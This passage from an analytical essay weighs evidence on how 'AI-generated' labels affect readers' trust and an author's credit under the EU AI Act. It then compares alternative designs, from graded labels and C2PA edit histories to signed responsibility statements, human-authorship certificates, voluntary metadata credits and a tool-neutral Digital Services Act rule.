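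The review is compatible with the small effects in the larger experiments, because its typical study had about 336 participants, too few to reliably detect a difference of a few percentage points. A label probably lowers belief, but by so little that an individual author might never notice.

### What people assume "AI-generated" means

Altay and Gilardi's second experiment is more relevant to the objection. Participants in the United States and the United Kingdom rated ten headlines on six-point scales, and some participants first received a definition of "AI-generated". The table compares the ratings of labelled headlines with those of unlabelled headlines of the same kind.

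| Meaning of the label, as explained to participants | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Down 0.10 points |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | Down 0.08 points |
| A journalist chose the topic and supplied sources; AI wrote a first draft | No significant effect |
| A journalist wrote the article; AI improved its clarity and style | No significant effect |

When a label came without an explanation, participants reacted much as they did when they believed that AI had done everything. Asked what such a label meant, they agreed most with the answer that AI had written the whole article.

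This is the best evidence for the critics' claim about readers. The policy officer's report resembles the last row of the table, but a reader who saw only "AI-generated" might assume it matched the second row and so underestimate her work, even though the label is literally accurate. The experiment did not measure who participants thought deserved credit, so the loss of credit is an inference.

Explaining the label removed the measurable effect, which suggests that the effect came from missing information rather than a fixed hostility to AI. But participants had to answer a question about the definition before they saw any headlines, and then read the definition again. Somebody scrolling through a news feed would rarely give a label that much attention.

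*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people correctly connected "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" with AI, but took "manipulated" on its own to mean that someone intended to mislead them. A publisher who shortened Article 50's "generated or manipulated" to "manipulated" could therefore make an honest edit seem deceptive. The EU's icon avoids this by using "modified".

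Adding more detail to a label does not always help the author. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes research on long news disclosures that covered human oversight and accountability as well as the use of AI. Readers checked sources more often but reported less trust and were less willing to subscribe, even though they said they preferred detailed disclosures. In another study, readers responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it used them to protect someone's privacy than when it said it used them to save money. With either explanation, the images still reduced trust in the publisher compared with photographs.

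### Trust in the person behind the work

Writers who fear a "scarlet letter" worry more about what people will think of them than about a headline's accuracy rating. In 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants, Schilke and Reimann tested how disclosing AI use affects people's view of the user. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* reports that disclosure made people trust the user less because they saw the practice as less legitimate, whether or not they already suspected AI involvement. LeeYouk adds that trust fell under both voluntary and compulsory disclosure.

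These experiments give good grounds for the writers' fear, but they are weaker evidence that readers treat the machine as the maker. People who distrust the policy officer for using Claude hold her responsible for that choice, much as British participants blamed Robin more for using AI. A label can damage a person's reputation because readers see that person as the agent.

LeeYouk also interviewed two social media creators. One described a backlash against an artist who had used AI only to adjust the colours of an animation, and complained that a general AI label overshadowed the rest of the artist's work. The other had used AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout, but did not disclose it for fear that viewers would assume AI had made the entire post and scroll past it. Two interviews are too few to show how common such reactions are, but the second creator expected viewers to make the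 same mistake that Altay and Gilardi measured.

Readers seem to react more to the label than to the prose. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found no general loss of trust in AI-refined posts when they carried no label. Honest writers may therefore be better off not disclosing that they used AI. The lack of a label can also mislead readers, because a post could seem more credible when the AI added new material, even though nobody had verified the addition.

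The penalty may depend on how widespread readers think AI use is. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of AI and human writing. Readers mostly face such a mixture now, but if nearly everyone came to use AI for these texts, the penalty might fade, as Padolsey's comparison with calculators suggests.

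### More trust in content without a label

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested whether labelling some images changes how people judge the rest. They asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States whether the claims in news posts with images were true. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels on all the AI-generated images, and a third saw some labels in the wrong places. They mainly compared the first group with the other two.

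| Type of post | Effect of introducing labels |
|---|---|
| False claim with an AI-generated image | More people correctly rejected it |
| True claim with an AI-generated image | Fewer people correctly believed it |
| False claim with a human-made image | Fewer people correctly rejected it |
| True claim with a human-made image | No significant change |

Participants were slightly more likely to reject a false claim when its AI-generated image carried a label (84.9%) than when it did not (82.1%). But the groups that saw labels were slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have taken a label as a sign that a claim was false and the absence of one as a sign that it was true, although a photograph of a real flood can accompany a lie about where or when it happened.

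Altay and Gilardi looked for a similar effect on unlabelled headlines in both of their experiments and found none. The difference may arise because people often treat photographs as proof, but the two studies also used different questions and designs. The evidence for this risk is therefore stronger for images than for text. The risk could be substantial on social media, where most of the deep fakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues sampled had no platform label.

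In art, the contrast with AI may even benefit human makers. The title of *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* gives its main finding. An illustrator who works without AI could gain reputation from the labels on other people's work, which the critics rarely mention. None of this helps the critics' argument about the officer, however, because false trust in an unlabelled photograph does not make her any less the author of her report.

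Participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study still liked the idea of labels, and 75.7% wanted to see them on real platforms. But participants did not entirely trust the labels. In the group where every label was correct, 67.3% thought they had seen unlabelled AI-generated images.

### What Dutch news readers wanted to know

*AI-generated journalism* (Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues, 2024) examines the AI Act's transparency rules using a survey of 1,448 people in the Netherlands. In an experiment, 227 of them saw a headline about a donation to the national museum or an increase in immigration, with a note that either a human journalist or AI had written the article.

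Among respondents, 60.3% agreed that they would feel manipulated if AI had written their news "instead of a human journalist" and nobody had told them, while 21.5% disagreed. This supports telling readers about AI use, but the statement supplied the word "manipulated" and described AI as completely replacing the journalist. It did not cover a journalist who used AI to polish her own article.

Piasecki and colleagues conclude that the editorial exception harms readers' interests, because people would feel manipulated even if an editor had reviewed the text. The survey does not establish this, since the statement shown to respondents did not mention an editor. Some respondents might have been satisfied to learn that a person had checked the facts and accepted responsibility.

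The researchers also asked what readers wanted to be able to do:

- 38.1% wanted to be able to complain to the news organisation.
- 29.9% wanted more information about how the news was produced and distributed, while 45.4% did not.
- 24.3% wanted to be able to talk to the editor.

Piasecki and colleagues also report "moderately high agreement" with having options to filter out news from the source and to report an article. The averages were 3.85 and 3.90, just below the midpoint of 4 on a 1-to-7 scale, so the typical answer was closer to mild disagreement. Readers apparently want to know that AI wrote an article, but most are not asking for a detailed account of who did what.

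Trust, sharing and willingness to pay did not differ significantly between readers of the two notes. But only about a hundred people saw each note, so the experiment could easily have missed effects as small as those in the larger studies. It also had no group without a note. Piasecki and colleagues suggest studying whether simple labels reinforce the idea of autonomous machines, which is close to what the critics fear, but their own survey did not test this.

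### From visible labels to hidden marks

Nearly all of these experiments used labels or descriptions that participants could see. The hidden mark in the school meals report can affect the officer's reputation only if someone runs a detector and acts on the result or tells others about it.

People who use a detector also differ from survey participants in that they have chosen to check a text, often because they already suspect something. Schilke and Reimann found that existing suspicion did not remove the loss of trust, which suggests that a positive result could still lower these readers' trust. But a journalist who understands that a detection score does not measure human effort may be less likely to assume the text was fully automated than someone who glances at an icon. The experiments do not show which tendency is stronger.

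The evidence applies more readily when a social media platform reads a hidden mark and displays its own label, because the viewer sees much the same thing as the participants did. A designer whose image triggers a bare "AI" label on Instagram therefore has more reason for concern than the officer does about her unlabelled report.

Institutions apply rules as well as forming impressions. *AI and authorship* sets out a scholarly publishing policy that requires authors to name the AI tool, its version where available, its provider, when they used it and for which tasks. A watermark in a manuscript would add little to a full disclosure. Without a disclosure, it would give an editor reason to ask whether the author had broken the rules, which is a question about honesty and not about whether Claude deserves credit.

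Todd Carpenter, who heads the standards organisation NISO, worries in The Scholarly Kitchen that a yes-or-no flag will lead people to make "uninformed snap judgments", just as they assume that every article in a leading journal is sound. He says a full AI disclosure for his own article would list dictation software, Microsoft Word's automatic corrections, Claude for fact-checking and criticism, and Google Gemini for finding a reference. He thinks none of these tools wrote the text in the way a generative system produces content. His concern fits the experiments on unexplained labels, but he offers no data on what editors do with detected marks.

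A school faces the same difficulty. If a pupil drafts an essay in her first language and has Claude translate it, a detector may find the watermark in the English version. That might be enough to show a breach if the school bans chatbots altogether. But if the school permits translation, the teacher would still have to look at the original draft or talk to the pupil to find out whether the argument was hers.

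## Labels that would record the human contribution

DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), a law firm's guide, compares the EU's marks to the hallmarks often stamped on English silver. Those hallmarks give the standard of the metal, the place and year of testing, and the maker's initials. A mark under Article 50 resembles the stamp for the metal, but it has no equivalent of the maker's initials.

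Several label designs could record the human contribution. Suppose the policy officer drafts her school meals report herself, has Claude rewrite it and then edits the result by hand. A label that records only AI involvement leaves out her drafting and editing. Whether another design does better depends on what it records, who supplies the information and whether anyone else can check it.

### Graded labels

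The simplest remedy is to label generated and assisted work separately. The European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), the first draft of the Code of Practice, would have required signatories to sort deep fakes and public-interest text into "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" content. An article that a system wrote from a prompt counted as fully AI-generated, while a person's text that AI had rewritten counted as AI-assisted. The officer's report would therefore have received the milder label if it had needed one. The deployer would have chosen the category. The draft also included plans for an interactive icon that readers could open to see exactly what AI had generated or changed.

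However, "AI-assisted" was a broad category that included beauty filters that change a person's apparent age, recordings that mix real and cloned voices, and noise removal that makes an interviewee seem to be somewhere else. "Fully AI-generated" treated all prompting alike, as did the Code's later "GENERATED" icon. The draft's stated aim was to show "the granularity of the deceitful elements", and a scale of possible deception gives readers little information about who deserves credit.

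The second draft, published in March 2026, dropped both categories, which the Commission presented as simplification. *What Counts as AI-Generated?* (aicentral) suggests instead that the Commission had tried to define the boundary and failed. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, objected that the draft still expected deployers to choose between labels but no longer explained how, so two platforms could label the same file differently.

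WITNESS asked for one of two consistent systems. In the first, a neutral icon would open a record of how the content was made. This would be easy to introduce, but readers would have to interpret the record themselves. In the second, the Code would keep the categories and add shared rules for telling them apart. Readers would understand these labels faster, but the rules would be hard to agree on. The final Code accepts a plain icon and makes the finer labels optional, so it avoids the disagreement over rules.

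The line is hard to draw because AI involvement comes in many small steps. DLA Piper mentions a tool that removes a blemish from a photograph, one that adjusts the colours, and one that increases the resolution using patterns learned from other pictures. The last adds detail the camera never recorded, yet the picture may look less altered than it would after a change of colour.

Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, distinguishes full generation, material modification and minor assistance. She argues that what matters is whether AI "materially changes the communicative status of content", not whether someone used it. This is a sensible test for deception but works less well for credit, because Claude could replace most of the officer's sentences without changing the report's message, or change the message by altering a single figure while leaving the officer's authorship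 almost intact.

Outsiders would also struggle to check a grade. A detector can suggest that Claude took part, but only the drafts would show whether "assisted" was accurate, and a deployer who wants credit has a reason to choose that label. Sekwenz therefore wants people to be able to see why content received a label and to challenge it. She cites a study of TikTok's COVID-19 warnings in which 37.3% of the videos examined carried a warning despite containing benign information, while 7.7% were harmful or misleading and had none. Those labels had a different purpose, but the study shows how often a large platform can misclassify content.

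More grades also mean more labels to learn. Meta (2026) warns that a growing number of labels and disclosures could end up "overwhelming people". Meta has an interest in keeping labels few because it would have to display many of them, but the concern is reasonable. IP STARS suggests keeping the visible notice short and putting the details in the machine-readable mark for anyone who wants them. But its reading of Article 50(5) would extend visible notices to content that now needs only a hidden mark, so the officer's reviewed report would gain the label that critics fear.

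### Edit histories and metadata terms

An edit history avoids choosing one label for the whole work by listing what happened to it. Content Credentials can record each operation, the software that performed it and the time. They can also use standard terms from the news industry's metadata vocabulary:

- "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" means that a generative model made the content.
- "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia" means that the content combines generated and other material, such as a photograph in which AI has filled in a missing corner.
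- "humanEdits" means that a person changed the content with tools that are not generative.

If a designer photographs an empty flat, has AI add a sofa and then corrects the colours herself, a signed provenance record can list all three steps. That is fairer to her than a bare "AI" label. The software adds the entries as she works, and anyone with a compatible tool can check the signature.

A valid signature does not prove that the record is complete. Software can record that the designer moved a lamp, but not that she spent an hour deciding where to put it. If she uses a program that does not support the standard, a step may be missing, and the whole record can disappear when she uploads the file.

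People can also abuse an accurate record. aicentral describes a Microsoft research report on attacks that make authentic content appear synthetic, or the reverse. For instance, someone might use an AI tool to change a few pixels in a genuine photograph of a politician, then cite the record of AI involvement to dismiss the picture. A yes-or-no flag would make this trick easier, but a history showing how much of the picture was changed, and where, would help counter it.

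EU law permits edit histories but does not require them. The European Commission's Guidelines state that providers need not keep a full record of where content came from and how it changed. The Code encourages richer metadata but leaves it optional. WITNESS wanted this metadata to be compulsory for what it calls system provenance, meaning the tools, models and operations used and their order. It also wanted personal provenance, such as names and original source files, to be protected by default. The distinction is sound, since a reader can learn that AI replaced the background of a picture without learning who asked for the change.

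### Text in which human and AI passages alternate

Edit histories work best for images and other files. For text, *Transparency as Architecture* (Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) found that no shared format can represent the origin of passages in which human and AI contributions alternate. The paper examined AI systems that help journalists check facts. Such a system picks out a claim, retrieves evidence, judges whether the claim is true and writes a justification, which a journalist then revises and publishes.

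The human contribution is hard to record when a person revises the system's text. Suppose the system writes "About a third of pupils eat school meals" and a journalist changes it to "Only 34% of pupils eat a school lunch". The new sentence keeps some of the system's words, but the more precise figure and the disapproving "only" are hers. A format could tag each word, but the tags would not settle who wrote the sentence. Her changes also weaken the watermark. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that human editing "destroys the provenance chain", so the record gets worse as the person contributes more.

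Schmitt and colleagues also found that existing formats do not describe sources well enough. A verdict may rest on five documents, each with a different degree of confidence. Dublin Core, a general standard for describing documents, and Schema.org, a vocabulary for web pages, cannot adequately express this. C2PA offers too little support for closely mixed text, and they recommend extending it.

A newsroom that saves every version of an article can still separate the human contribution from the AI's, so the claim that this is no longer possible is too strong. Programmers have long used version control, which records who changed which line and when, and an editor could compare the system's draft with the published article in the same way. Newsrooms lack a common format that shows readers this history and keeps it attached when somebody copies a paragraph into an email.

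Providers can comply with Article 50(2) without the missing format, since the final Code requires only a watermark for free-form text. But without that format, they cannot offer the officer a reliable record of her share. The marked-up copy of the second draft that WITNESS submitted includes a partial substitute, encouraging providers to let users download a signed copy of the AI system's text. The signed copy was meant to certify AI origin, but the officer could also present it alongside her own draft and the final report to show what she had changed. She would have to keep all three versions, and readers would have to want to compare them.

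### Signed statements of human responsibility

A publisher can avoid measuring contributions by stating who is responsible for the work. For the school meals report, the charity might state that a named colleague checked the facts on a certain date and that the charity accepts editorial responsibility. It could sign the statement cryptographically so that readers could verify that the charity issued it for that version of the text.

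The Code does not require a record of each review, but DLA Piper expects publishers, banks, insurers and consumer brands that rely on the editorial exception to want one showing who reviewed a text, against which policy, and who took responsibility. An inspector could compare this record with the reviewer's notes or emails. Without those notes or emails, the inspector would know only that somebody had signed, which a manager could do for 50 articles in an afternoon.

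This design answers part of the objection because it gives a person or organisation the role that critics think the law gives a machine. It also helps readers judge whether they can rely on the text. But the same statement would fit a report that Claude had written from a one-line prompt, provided the colleague had checked it. The statement would not mention the officer's research unless the charity chose to add it.

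### Certificates of human authorship

Some organisations certify human-made work instead of labelling AI-generated work. The Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books in January 2025. Authors can still use AI for minor tasks such as checking spelling and grammar, and the Guild relies on them to declare that they qualify. The mark is a trademark, so the Guild can take action against anyone who misuses it.

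Like graded labels, these certificates have to separate trivial from substantial AI use. In The Scholarly Kitchen, Todd Carpenter writes that all his uses of AI for his article, including having Claude critique the draft, would count as trivial under the standards of another certifier, ProudlyHuman. Yet good criticism can change an argument more than copyediting can, even if the author writes every word of the revision. A standard based mainly on who chose the words will not count that kind of help.

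The declarations are also difficult to check. A detected watermark might expose a false one, but the absence of a watermark does little to confirm that a declaration is true, since an author could rewrite a chatbot's ideas in her own words. More fundamentally, the certificate does not help the people who raised the objection. The officer could not claim it for a report that Claude had rewritten, even though the research and the argument were hers. It would benefit novelists who avoid AI, and the officer might look worse by comparison.

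### Privacy and the voluntary credit

The most direct way to credit the officer would be to put her name in the mark. In its Guidelines, the Commission rules this out by telling providers to keep information about a work's creator out of marking and detection. A mark has to stay with the content to be useful, so a name in it would go wherever the content goes, including to people the writer has good reason to hide from.

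Carpenter illustrates the danger with Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency who leaked a classified report in 2017 and was sentenced to more than five years in prison. He attributes her arrest to invisible tracking dots on the printed pages. In its affidavit, the FBI relied instead on logs of who had printed the report and on Winner's email contact with the news outlet. Still, the pages did carry the dots, and a hidden identifier in every AI-assisted text would put many more sources at risk. Carpenter adds that nothing indicates Anthropic is tracking its users' texts so closely.

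A voluntary credit avoids most of this conflict. Under the European Commission's final Code, a provider may insert personal data into a file's metadata at a user's request if doing so complies with data protection law. The Code encourages providers to keep such data separate from the AI mark. The IPTC takes this as support for a type of C2PA entry that lets publishers add their own description of the content. The officer could ask for a line in the PDF stating that she did the research and edited the final text, and leaving it out would not affect detection.

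Some difficulties remain:

- **Display.** The IPTC notes that the Code tells providers to include additional information from the metadata in detection results, so a detector might display the officer's name, which would conflict with the Guidelines. A detector could respect both texts by opening the credit only as a separate step that the reader requests.
- **Pressure.** An employer might insist that staff fill in the field. If most writers used it, readers might also become suspicious of those who did not.
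- **Withdrawal.** A person who agreed to be named may later want to disappear from the record. WITNESS proposed letting companies remove personal information on request while leaving the technical history in place.
- **Truth.** The signature cannot show that the officer did the research.

A credit in the metadata is also lost when someone copies the text out of the file. Printed bylines have the same weaknesses, and publishers have long managed with them. For most writers, an acknowledgement on the first page would do as much as a credit in the metadata, and more people would read it.

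### A rule that ignores the tool

All these designs add information about people to a system that starts from the use of AI. The law could instead disregard the tool, as Article 35(1)(k) of the Digital Services Act does. Without mentioning AI, it covers generated or manipulated images, audio and video that closely resemble real people, things or events and falsely appear authentic or truthful. Sekwenz explains that very large platforms and search engines can respond to the risks of such content by marking it prominently and giving users an easy way to report it.

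| | Article 50 of the AI Act | Article 35(1)(k) of the Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Providers and professional users of AI | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Fake photograph made by hand in an editing program | Not covered | Covered |
| Deep fake that an individual posts for personal reasons | Hidden mark, but no duty to label | Covered |
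| Unreviewed AI text on a public matter | Hidden mark and visible label | Not covered |
| Legal force | A duty in each case | One of several measures against systemic risks |

A general rule of this kind would remove the basis for the tool objection, because a label reading "altered image" does not refer to a machine. It would also treat equally deceptive pictures alike, however they were made, and cover many of the personal deep fakes that Article 50(4) leaves unlabelled.

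The drawback of the general rule is that a platform has to judge whether each item will mislead anyone, whereas a provider can mark everything its image generator produces without making that judgement. Sekwenz warns that users may be unable to recognise AI content or may make false allegations on purpose, and that politicians may dismiss genuine recordings as fake. The Commission's Guidelines point out that machine-readable marks can help large platforms find AI content and label it. If the general rule replaced Article 50, platforms would have to judge each item without that evidence.

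Platforms might also remove or demote content instead of labelling it, and a creator who dislikes an "AI" label might dislike removal much more. Sekwenz examined the EU database in which platforms report their moderation decisions and found about 153 million statements filed under "synthetic media" between September 2023 and April 2026. Platforms reported removing content in roughly 85% of these statements, demoting it in 12%, and labelling it in less than 1%. She cautions that the figures do not show whether platforms acted because the content was synthetic, or how often they label content outside this reporting system.

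The general rule would need a counterpart for text. Lawmakers could, for example, require a notice on any unchecked article about a public matter, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. That would protect readers without mentioning AI, but it would regulate a vast amount of ordinary human writing, and freedom of expression would be a strong argument against it.

### One report, seven records

Suppose the officer writes her draft on Monday and Claude rewrites it completely on Tuesday. On Wednesday she restores several of her own paragraphs and corrects a figure. A colleague checks the facts on Thursday, and the charity publishes the report as a PDF on Friday. The designs would attach these records:

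| Design | Record attached to the report | What readers still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Mark under Article 50(2) | "AI-generated or manipulated" | That the officer did anything |
| Graded label | "AI-assisted" | Who did what, and how much |
| Edit history | "Text supplied by user, Monday. Rewritten by Claude, Tuesday. Edited by user, Wednesday." | Where the ideas and figures came from |
| Responsibility statement | "Facts checked by a named colleague, Thursday. The charity holds editorial responsibility." | Who wrote the report |
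| Human-authorship certificate | None, because Claude's rewrite was more than minor help | That the research was human |
| Voluntary credit | "Research, argument and final editing by the officer. Rewriting by Claude." | Whether this is true |
| Rule that ignores the tool | None, because Article 35(1)(k) does not cover text | Anything about how the report came about |

The edit history depends on a solution to the format problem that Schmitt and colleagues describe. The graded label would be voluntary in this case, because the colleague's review exempts the report from visible labelling.

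Only the voluntary credit mentions the officer's research, and it relies more on her word than the other records do. Software can record the rewrite on Tuesday, but it has no record of her telephoning schools or working out the argument. Suppose a less diligent colleague has another chatbot write a report on Monday, pastes it into Claude on Tuesday and changes a few words on Wednesday. His edit history would look exactly like hers, because Claude's software would record his pasted text as "supplied by user". To tell the two reports apart, an editor would have to ask for the notes and figures behind them.
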